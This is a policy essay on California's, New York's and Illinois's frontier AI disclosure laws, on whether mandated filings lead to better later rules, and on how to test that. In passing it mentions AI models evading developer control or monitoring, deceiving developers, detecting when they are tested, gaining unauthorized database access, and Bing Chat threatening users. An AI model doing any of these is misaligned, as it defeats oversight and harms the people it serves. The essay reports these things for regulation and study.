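# Mandated AI disclosures as evidence for later rules and laws

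## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and who receives it

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain serious incidents to the state. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027.

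None of these laws sets a level of safety that models must reach. One reason to start by requiring disclosure is that the information should help governments write better rules later. In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Legislature wrote of "building a robust and transparent evidence environment". It also acknowledged that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models come to pose catastrophic risks.

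These laws are disclosure-first statutes, which make companies report or publish information before any law sets the safety level they must meet. Substantive rules, by contrast, require or forbid conduct, for example by mandating tests, audits or a shutdown capability. California came close to adopting substantive rules in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before they began training a model, and to undergo annual independent audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 is its narrower successor.

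SB 53 does not fit the definition perfectly. Large developers decide what to commit to in the safety frameworks they publish, but they must then comply with those frameworks, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if they do not.

Later substantive rules could be statutes passed by legislators or regulations written by executive agencies. Regulations bind companies much as statutes do, but an agency can write one only where a statute gives it the power, and it usually has to publish a draft and take public comment first. Under SB 53, state agencies receive a good deal of information but have little power to rewrite the law. Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the main definitions by regulation. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes to them and the Legislature decides.

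### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which is further training that adjusts an existing model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

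Most of the filing duties apply to large frontier developers, and only they face civil penalties. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a serious incident would break the law, but the penalty section would not apply to it. New York and Illinois make the same distinction.

Nearly all the required filings concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the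 control of its developer or user. Harm from bad medical advice, for example, falls outside the definition however many people it affects.

### The information SB 53 makes developers produce

The main public document is the frontier AI framework, a written account of how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must produce one. They post it on their own websites and file nothing with the state, so officials and the public read the same text. It has to cover ten subjects, among them:

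- the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards that follow
- its use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that determine what a model does)
- its response to serious incidents
- the risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. Major developers already published similar documents voluntarily, but the Legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. But SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which leaves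 a lot of room for answers with little detail.

A second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They may include all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that developers usually issue with a model.

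SB 53 requires a public report on a new model when the developer deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months without having to publish a report on it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The law does not prescribe a method for the assessments or a minimum number of them, so developers must summarize only those they carry out. The summaries are exempt from the California Public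 Records Act, and within Cal OES only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

Incident reports also go to Cal OES. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include certain deaths and injuries, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, though Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a single portal for both incident reports and internal-use risk summaries. Incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

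Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the statute gives the developer 24 hours to notify whatever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". That might be a police force, so Cal OES may not be the first agency to hear about the most dangerous events. Counsel Stack, a legal database, carries the same wording in its copy of the codified section. Summaries of the law tend to present the urgent notice as a faster version of the same filing. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), for example, describes a 15-day window for notifying Cal OES that "shrinks to 24 hours".

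The company produces all of these documents, but whistleblower reports come from its staff. SB 53 protects covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report their employer if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate. A frontier developer may not retaliate, or use a contract or policy to stop them.

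Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures made through it with officers and directors every quarter. Reports made to the state are exempt from public-records requests.

### What reaches lawmakers from January 2027

Much of this information goes no further than the agency that receives it unless it is forwarded. Cal OES and the Attorney General may, but need not, forward individual incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. They must produce a yearly digest.

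Cal OES must report anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports go to the Legislature and the Governor, and both duties begin on 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the two offices to send these reports but does not require them to publish them, although National Law Review describes them as published summaries.

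By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology, which manages the state government's information technology, must send the Legislature recommendations from California's yearly review of which models and developers the law covers. This is the only one of the three reports that must include recommendations, and they are limited to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The statute does not ask the department to recommend, for example, that California require a particular test.

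Internal-use risk summaries have no assigned place in any of the three. The Cal OES report covers incidents, and the clause that lets officials forward documents to the Legislature mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports but not the summaries. SB 53 does not forbid Cal OES from using the summaries when it advises lawmakers, but these filings, which describe risk before anyone is hurt, still have the weakest route to lawmakers.

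### How New York and Illinois differ

New York nearly adopted a substantive rule. The RAISE bill that its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and contains no such prohibition. It also adopts a revenue test for large frontier developers, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats as part of a wider move toward California's law.

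Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one regulatory template, and they define frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in almost the same words. The statutes differ mostly in who receives the filings, how fast, and who checks them.

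| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
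| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| State recipient of whistleblower reports | Attorney General | None in the act | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
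| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| First yearly report to lawmakers | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The disclosure statement is more like a registration than a safety filing. It identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and its contact people. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current statement, and each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no equivalent, so under SB 53 a company determines for itself whether it is covered, and there is no official list to check that against.

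The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no start date for the duty to publish a transparency report, so the duty presumably begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The risk summaries in those reports must describe assessments that the developer made under its framework, but the act does not require a framework until a year later. This gap may matter little in practice, because a large frontier developer subject to SB 53 should already have a framework.

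The audit is the biggest departure. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent third-party audits of frontier developers. That is a substantive rule by the definition above, so SB 315 is a disclosure-first statute with one substantive requirement. An auditor with no financial interest in the company gets access to unredacted material, reports whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor measures the company against the framework the company wrote, so a clean audit would show that it kept its commitments but would be little evidence of whether they were strict enough. Still, the audit would give lawmakers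 an account of the developer's practices from an outsider who had seen the underlying documents, which SB 53 does not require.

New York and Illinois also require broader yearly reports. In both states, the agency that receives incident reports must include any updates to the law that it recommends and any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. In California, Cal OES will receive the incident reports but has no duty to recommend anything. That duty falls to the Department of Technology, which has no guaranteed access to the incident reports.

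## The argument for requiring disclosure before substantive rules

California's disclosure-first law followed the veto of SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and which would have regulated frontier developers directly. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols, audits and a shutdown capability, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, set auditing standards and update by regulation which models the law covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, *SB 53* (2025).

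Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He said that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of where the technology and its risks were heading. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he had enlisted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to help produce such an analysis.

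Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, disputed from the beginning that California was short of evidence. In a California State Senate press release, he said that leading AI experts had helped craft the bill and rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis.

Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It borrowed the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence,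 a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. Although Newsom had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading, the report mostly set out a plan for collecting evidence through "evidence-generating policy", chiefly public transparency, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

Wiener then rewrote SB 53, which had been a narrower bill, around the working group's recommendations. The Legislature's finding about a "robust and transparent evidence environment" repeats a phrase from the group's list of principles.

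The clearest statement of the law's purpose came later, in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues wrote that responding too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while delay could leave society vulnerable to serious risks. They wrote that SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for future policies, and that it should not be the last law on the subject. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, and Cuéllar worked on both. Because of this overlap, *Trust but Verify* is good evidence of the approach's purpose but weaker evidence that it works.

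### Uncertainty as a reason to regulate

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) list Newsom's veto message among several recent calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. They don't object to using evidence, but they argue that demanding strong evidence before passing any law can make that evidence harder to get, because much of it is held by companies that have little reason to release it. They compare such demands to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' habit of calling for more research to delay regulation.

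Their proposal rests on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly.

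They list 15 objectives that a government could pursue without first deciding which AI risks are real. These include registering frontier models, documenting computing resources and shutdown procedures, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully met one of the 15 by having a government AI institute, which they thought might close.

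SB 53 is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted, but their process category covers more than disclosure. It includes mandatory risk assessments by the developer and by independent third parties. These assessments are substantive rules as defined above. SB 53 does not require model registration or independent assessments, so someone persuaded by Casper and colleagues could reasonably think it requires too little.

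### What has to be true

None of these documents sets the argument out step by step. It needs five premises:

1. Developers know things that lawmakers need to know.
2. A legal mandate will get that information out of them.
3. The information will reach the people who write rules, in a form they can use.
4. Someone will have the power and the will to act on it.
5. The resulting rule will be enough of an improvement to justify the wait.

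The argument fails if any one of the five is false. If, for illustration, each has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones above it are true, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

Someone can also believe that disclosure will improve later rules and still want a substantive rule today. California could have required both at once, as SB 1047 would have done. The case against doing both depends on the claim that the improvement justifies the wait, and I expect most of the disagreement with SB 1047's supporters to be about that claim.

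### Do developers know things that lawmakers need?

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that frontier developers have "the most holistic information" about what their models can do and how they might cause harm. They supported this with examples from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies publicly stressed doubt that smoking was harmful, even though their own research confirmed it. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted warming with 63–83% accuracy. In both cases, regulators would have benefited from seeing this research.

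More recent examples come from AI companies' documents. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The working group cited both as signs that the evidence of risk had grown since its March draft.

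But AI developers may know far less than the tobacco companies did. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology, and that disclosure is only as useful as what the discloser knows. Methods for testing models are immature, and some models can detect that they are being tested, which could make the results misleadingly reassuring. Developers also see little of what happens after they release a model's weights for anyone to download.

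I think the premise holds up well for events inside the company, such as test results, security failures and internal use of unreleased models. It is much weaker for effects on the rest of society.

### Will a mandate get the information out?

Voluntary disclosure has left large gaps. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on how much they make public, the average was 31% on risk mitigation and 15% on their models' effects after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of what caused them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that a plaintiff could later use in court, and a mandate can override that advice.

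Some people who commented on the draft California report replied that AI companies already publish safety reports and are far more cooperative than tobacco companies were. This is a fair reason to expect a smaller benefit from a mandate, since the benefit is only what the mandate adds to voluntary disclosure. The working group's best recent evidence came from documents that companies had published voluntarily.

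A bigger worry is that companies will comply with the wording of a mandate while revealing little. Because SB 53 sets no minimum number of internal-use risk assessments, a company that expects an awkward result can run fewer of them or write down less. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail" and publish their internal-use assessments. Developers now send confidential summaries of those assessments to Cal OES instead.

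Some companies may not report at all. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions and with an earlier AI rule in New York. Like SB 53, that rule left companies to decide whether they were covered. The working group found that incident reporting works better when companies and regulators both want to fix the problem, or when the law protects those who report.

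### Will it reach rule-writers in a usable form?

Anyone drafting a testing requirement needs to know which test to require and what result should trigger a safeguard. A long public document about a company's approach to risk may contain neither piece of information.

Public disclosure helps because rule drafters do not have to do all the analysis themselves. Academics, journalists and advocacy groups can compare companies' documents and bring the results to lawmakers. Bommasani and colleagues favored public disclosure partly because governments have so few people to do this work. They also argued that a standard format for incident reports would let an agency spot patterns that no single company could see.

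Both routes depend on material that people can compare and on staff who can interpret it. Many of the relevant tests have no common standards, and under SB 53 each company chooses its own danger thresholds. Reviewing reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. SB 53 covers far fewer companies, so California's costs should be much lower, but Cal OES still needs people who understand frontier models. It has hired at least one, Michael Chen, who previously worked on *Trust but Verify*.

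The working group also addressed a criticism it called "transparency washing", where disclosure replaces real change. It responded in part that governments should have a concrete plan for analyzing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. SB 53 requires yearly reports to lawmakers, but it does not specify what question about future rules the filings should help answer. Legislators might learn from an incident summary that four events occurred, but not what to require.

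### Will anyone have the power and the will to act?

California has moved quickly on AI legislation. The working group published its report in June 2025, and Newsom signed a law based on it in September, exactly a year after his veto. In September 2026 he signed two more AI laws, one setting standards for organizations that verify AI systems and one creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies building the most powerful systems. In a Carnegie survey that spring, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. These events don't establish that SB 53's filings influenced the new laws, but they are evidence against the idea that California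 would pass a disclosure law and then lose interest.

Still, the veto of SB 1047 shows that evidence may matter little. Better information can persuade an official who is unsure how dangerous frontier models are, but it may not sway one whose main concern is keeping AI companies in California. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto, arguing that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and put the state's position as the global center of AI at risk. Lawmakers cannot use an incident report to check that claim.

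SB 1047 would have let the Board of Frontier Models respond to new information by writing regulations, at least on which models the law covered and how audits should work. Under SB 53, state agencies can only recommend changes, so acting on almost any lesson from the filings will require a new bill and a governor willing to sign it.

Passing a bill is harder in Washington. After the 2026 midterm elections, Wiblin argued in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could plausibly get 60 votes in the Senate, but that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. He expected an override to be difficult without weakening the bill so much that it did little.

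### Will the better rule be worth the wait?

Early rules can become outdated. In the months after the SB 1047 veto, developers made large gains by having models use more computing power while answering questions, as well as during training. This weakened the link between a model's abilities and the computation used to train it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should not rely on training computation alone to decide which models to regulate. If a legislature had written detailed safety requirements in 2024, some might have been out of date by the following summer.

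But waiting does not guarantee that lawmakers will use what they learn. The extra year after SB 1047 produced better advice about whom to regulate, but the Legislature took only part of it. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and combines it with a revenue test, although the working group had advised against generic company-level thresholds.

Waiting can also do harm, as the working group's own historical cases show. The first modern seat belt appeared in 1959, but the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Researchers warned about weak security on computer networks years before a student's self-copying program infected 5–10% of all machines on the internet in 1988. By the time the internet became a commercial network, many of its insecure design choices were hard to undo. The group warned that the opportunity to govern AI might also pass,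 and that society has far less time to act than it had with seat belts.

The risks have already become more concrete. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. The harm a delay allows depends on how fast capabilities grow in the meantime, which must be calculated separately.

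I don't think the evidence dilemma is enough to show that disclosure requirements should come before substantive rules. It is a reason to avoid rigid rules that would be hard to correct, but a much weaker reason to avoid a modest requirement, such as an independent test before release, that would protect people now and also produce evidence.

### Does disclosure displace stronger law?

Some critics think that the search for evidence takes the place of regulation. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, compared Newsom's decision to commission a study to the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to derail legislation. They complained that the study's working group barely discussed liability, meaning companies' legal responsibility for harm their products cause. Because Newsom had endorsed the project, they feared that legislators would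 expect him to veto liability bills and so stop writing them. They also thought the state already had plenty of evidence of harm, including scams aimed at older people, nude deepfakes and discrimination by automated systems.

SB 53's history gives this argument some support. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, including its safety and liability provisions. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed yearly independent audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

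However, Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, so without SB 53 California might have passed no frontier AI law at all in 2025. Illinois then took the same basic model and added audits, and California went on to pass its evaluator laws. Stein and Harris themselves supported SB 53 but wished it went further. Their argument seems strongest on liability, where a working group that says nothing about it can still change what legislators think is possible.

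### Could disclosure be enough by itself?

Others doubt that substantive rules should follow, at least any time soon. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on *Trust but Verify* and now works at OpenAI, took a version of this view in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He acknowledged that the United States had no safety or security standards for frontier companies' models and was relying largely on faith in those companies. But he opposed imposing standards then, mainly because he doubted that policymakers could design them well.

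Disclosure can also change behavior without any later rule. If companies have to publish their safety practices, customers, investors and journalists can see which companies are doing less than others. Casper and colleagues add that courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors, which would give every company a reason to keep up. SB 53's penalties for broken commitments add to that pressure.

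These effects would make SB 53 worth having even if no legislator ever read a filing, but they don't show that further rules are unnecessary. Outsiders can pressure a company only over what they can see and understand, and a company can make weak commitments and keep all of them. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency is often insufficient without independent checks on what companies claim. Ball's doubts about policymakers' competence also leave open what should happen once policymakers know more, and a disclosure-first law is meant to inform them.

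### Should the purpose come before the data?

The opposite complaint is that governments should know how they will use information before they make companies collect and report it. The EPA has made a similar case for ending most of its greenhouse gas reporting program. Several people who commented on the draft California report asked the working group to explain how each disclosure would lead to accountability, and some wanted more attention to the costs.

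Supporters reasonably argue that disclosure need not cost much. Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, and they must file incident reports only when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to risk assessments, the most burdensome item on their list, before any law required them. SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties.

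Their answer about the purpose of disclosure is weaker. A legislature can say which decisions it hopes to make, such as whether to require outside testing, and ask for the facts that would bear on them. Nobody can name in advance every use for information about a new technology, and requiring that would block reports of the unexpected failures that matter most. But if the legislature names no decisions at all, companies may spend years reporting information that rule-writers don't need.

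## How to tell whether reported information improved a later rule

Lawmakers learn about AI from newspapers, researchers and company announcements whether or not a disclosure law exists, so a good rule that follows such a law might have been just as good without it. To find out whether the disclosures helped, we have to compare the rule with what lawmakers would have done without them.

Let R be the rule that lawmakers adopt after receiving the mandated reports. Let R₀ be the rule that the same lawmakers would have adopted on the same date without them. The reports made the rule better informed if two things are true:

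- R differs from R₀ because of something in the reports.
- V(R) > V(R₀), where V is the harm a rule can be expected to prevent, minus the cost of complying with it and enforcing it.

Either R or R₀ can be the absence of a rule. If a legislature concluded from incident reports that a danger it feared was not occurring and dropped an expensive testing requirement, that would count as a better-informed decision. Because both rules have the same date, the comparison leaves out any harm that occurred while lawmakers waited, so R could be much better than R₀ even if the legislature waited too long to adopt it.

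Nobody can observe R₀, so the evidence has to come from drafts, committee reports and the filings themselves.

### Three ways lawmakers use evidence

The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes a frequently cited typology by Carol Weiss, who studied what officials do with research. Three of her categories matter most here:

- **Instrumental use:** the information settles a provision. For example, legislators see how long companies take to notice incidents and set a reporting deadline to match.
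- **Conceptual use:** the information changes how lawmakers see the problem. Legislators who had thought only about models on sale to the public might start to worry about models that companies use internally.
- **Tactical use:** lawmakers cite the information to support or attack a proposal. Often it decorates a decision they have already made.

Weiss also listed imposed use, where a law requires officials to use evidence, for example when they set budgets. Other scholars add symbolic use, where an organization collects information without intending to take it seriously, sometimes to delay action. Højlund's thesis on the European Union's evaluation system starts from a similar idea, that organizations use evaluations to appear accountable rather than to improve policy. Because the thesis assumes this, it is not independent evidence for it.

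Instrumental use seems to be rare. Weiss wrote in 1979 that it takes "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to influence a policy decision directly. The National Research Council gives the US census as an exception, because a formula converts its results into seats in Congress. But the Council also cites an estimate that programs with evidence of effectiveness received about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion the federal government budgeted for nonmilitary discretionary programs in 2011, or less than 0.2%.

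Weiss thought conceptual use was probably the most common kind. In *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Conaway recalls Weiss's 1977 argument that officials turn to research mainly to understand a problem. This complicates the case for disclosure-first statutes, because the promise of better rules depends mostly on instrumental use. If Weiss was right, the filings are more likely to change what legislators worry about than to help them decide which test to require.

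A change in what legislators worry about could still be valuable, but it is hard to verify and isn't always an improvement. Weiss warned that ideas reach officials in partial, oversimplified or wrong forms, and that the result can be "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment.

The categories are also hard to tell apart in practice. Researchers cannot know what officials were thinking, and officials themselves probably could not say exactly how a report influenced them. A usable test therefore has to rely on documents that outsiders can check.

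### Four questions to ask about a rule

1. Was the information new to the people who wrote the rule?
2. Did it come from the mandate, and not from the press or from companies that would have volunteered it?
3. Can someone trace it to a particular provision or number?
4. Would the rule have been worse without it?

An evaluator can check whether information was new by comparing the filings with earlier hearings, committee analyses and published research. A filing can add new information about a familiar problem. For example, legislators may have heard that models sometimes evade monitoring but not know whether this happened twice last year or two hundred times.

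Whether reported information came from the mandate depends on what companies were already publishing. A finding from a system card does not count if the developer released the same finding before the law took effect. An employee's report should count if the law's whistleblower protections led the employee to come forward.

Traceable use means a documented link from reported information to a particular provision or number in a later rule. For example, a committee analysis might cite a figure from the filings beside the clause it supports, or an agency might use the filings to explain, in its notice of a regulation, why it chose one threshold over another. A mention of the filings in a preamble isn't enough, because the same mention could precede almost any provision.

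Earlier drafts are the best evidence of whether the filings improved a later rule. If a draft written before the filings arrived had the same provision as the final rule, the filings probably didn't improve it. Rival bills help too, as do laws from states whose legislators did not have the information.

Yes answers to all four questions are strong evidence that the mandate improved the rule. If lawmakers already had the information, would have received it anyway, or would have written an equally good rule without it, the mandate did not improve that rule. But if there is simply no record that they used the information, the question remains open. Internal-use risk summaries are confidential, so an official could change a draft because of one and be unable to explain why in public.

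The test will also miss evidence that gets a bill passed without changing its text. The National Research Council points out that opponents find it harder to ignore an argument backed by evidence, even if the people making it had already made up their minds. Sometimes a bill would fail without such evidence, even though the evidence didn't shape what the bill says. Anyone claiming this kind of influence should be able to show that votes changed, for example that legislators rejected a bill one year, accepted the same text the next, and cited the filings as their reason.

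### Two invented examples

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report every case in which a model evades monitoring, and it receives 40 reports in two years. Each report gives the date the incident began and the date the company noticed it. The gap between those dates is longer than 30 days in 22 cases and longer than 180 days in 2. The legislature is already considering a bill that would make developers keep records of their models' activity for 30 days. A committee analysis cites the figures from the reports, and the legislature changes the bill to require 180 days.

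This rule passes. The dates were new to the legislators, and companies had volunteered accounts of only three incidents, none with dates. The analysis connects the figures to the number in the law. The earlier draft shows what the legislature would probably have done without the dates. In 22 of the 40 cases (55%), that draft would have let developers delete the earliest records before noticing the incident. With the longer period, the share falls to 5%. Unless storing the records is very expensive, the change is an improvement.

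Even so, 180 days might be too short, because companies can report only the incidents they notice, and they are less likely to notice one after the records are gone. The filings showed that 30 days was too short, but they did not establish the best retention period.

Now suppose the same legislature passes a law requiring an outside test before a company releases a model. The sponsor mentions the 40 reports in every speech, and the law's preamble cites them. But the sponsor introduced the same text a year before the first report arrived, and gained enough votes to pass it after a newspaper published details of a leaked incident. None of the reports discusses whether an outside test would have caught the problem.

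The reports did not improve this rule. They contained some new facts, but the information that persuaded legislators came from the press. No provision can be traced to the reports, and the text would have been the same without them. Requiring outside tests may still be a good idea, but its success would not be evidence that the reporting mandate worked.

### Why regulators depend on the companies they regulate

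*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) explains that regulators need to know what is happening, what could improve it and what effects each option would have in order to write a good rule. The companies a rule would bind often know the most about all three, including what a proposed requirement would cost them. For instance, an AI developer knows how many weeks a given test would add to a release.

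An industry would rather withhold facts that may lead to costly regulation, but a single company's interests can differ from the industry's. Coglianese and colleagues point out that once one firm discloses information, the firm cannot take it back, and the government can use it to regulate the whole sector. The industry can therefore keep the information private only if every company stays silent. A company with unusually good safety practices might prefer to disclose, since a strict rule would cost its competitors more.

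Competitors may punish a company that is seen sharing information with regulators, so Coglianese and colleagues argue that regulators get information best informally and out of public view. They conclude that total transparency would reduce what the government learns, and that the law therefore has to balance the openness that prevents abuse against the privacy that lets companies speak freely. A well-known danger of informal contact is that regulators grow too sympathetic to the companies they talk to.

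A mandate solves part of this problem, because when every company has to file, none stands out as an informer. But the mandate covers only the facts the law lists, and a company can stay silent about everything else. The theory also suggests that developers will be more candid in SB 53's confidential filings than in their published frameworks. If so, outsiders will have the most trouble tracing the most useful information to a later rule.

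Companies can also hide information by supplying too much of it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this problem information capture. Regulators who must consider everything they receive can overlook important facts among the trivial ones, and groups with little money may stop participating because reading it all costs too much. A developer could comply with a duty to describe its tests by publishing several hundred pages in which an alarming result is easy to miss. A page limit would help readers, but it would also give the developer an excuse to leave that result out.

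Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, argues that officials' private rewards for gathering information may not match its value to society. An official who spends a month studying incident reports does all of that work, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Casper and colleagues cite Stephenson for the claim that governments often invest too little in seeking evidence when they design institutions.

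Stephenson also describes a trade-off between using information well and giving people a reason to acquire it. A legislature that keeps the final decision can weigh everything it hears, but staff who expect it to ignore their advice have less reason to do difficult research. California may face this problem, since its agencies can only recommend changes to SB 53.

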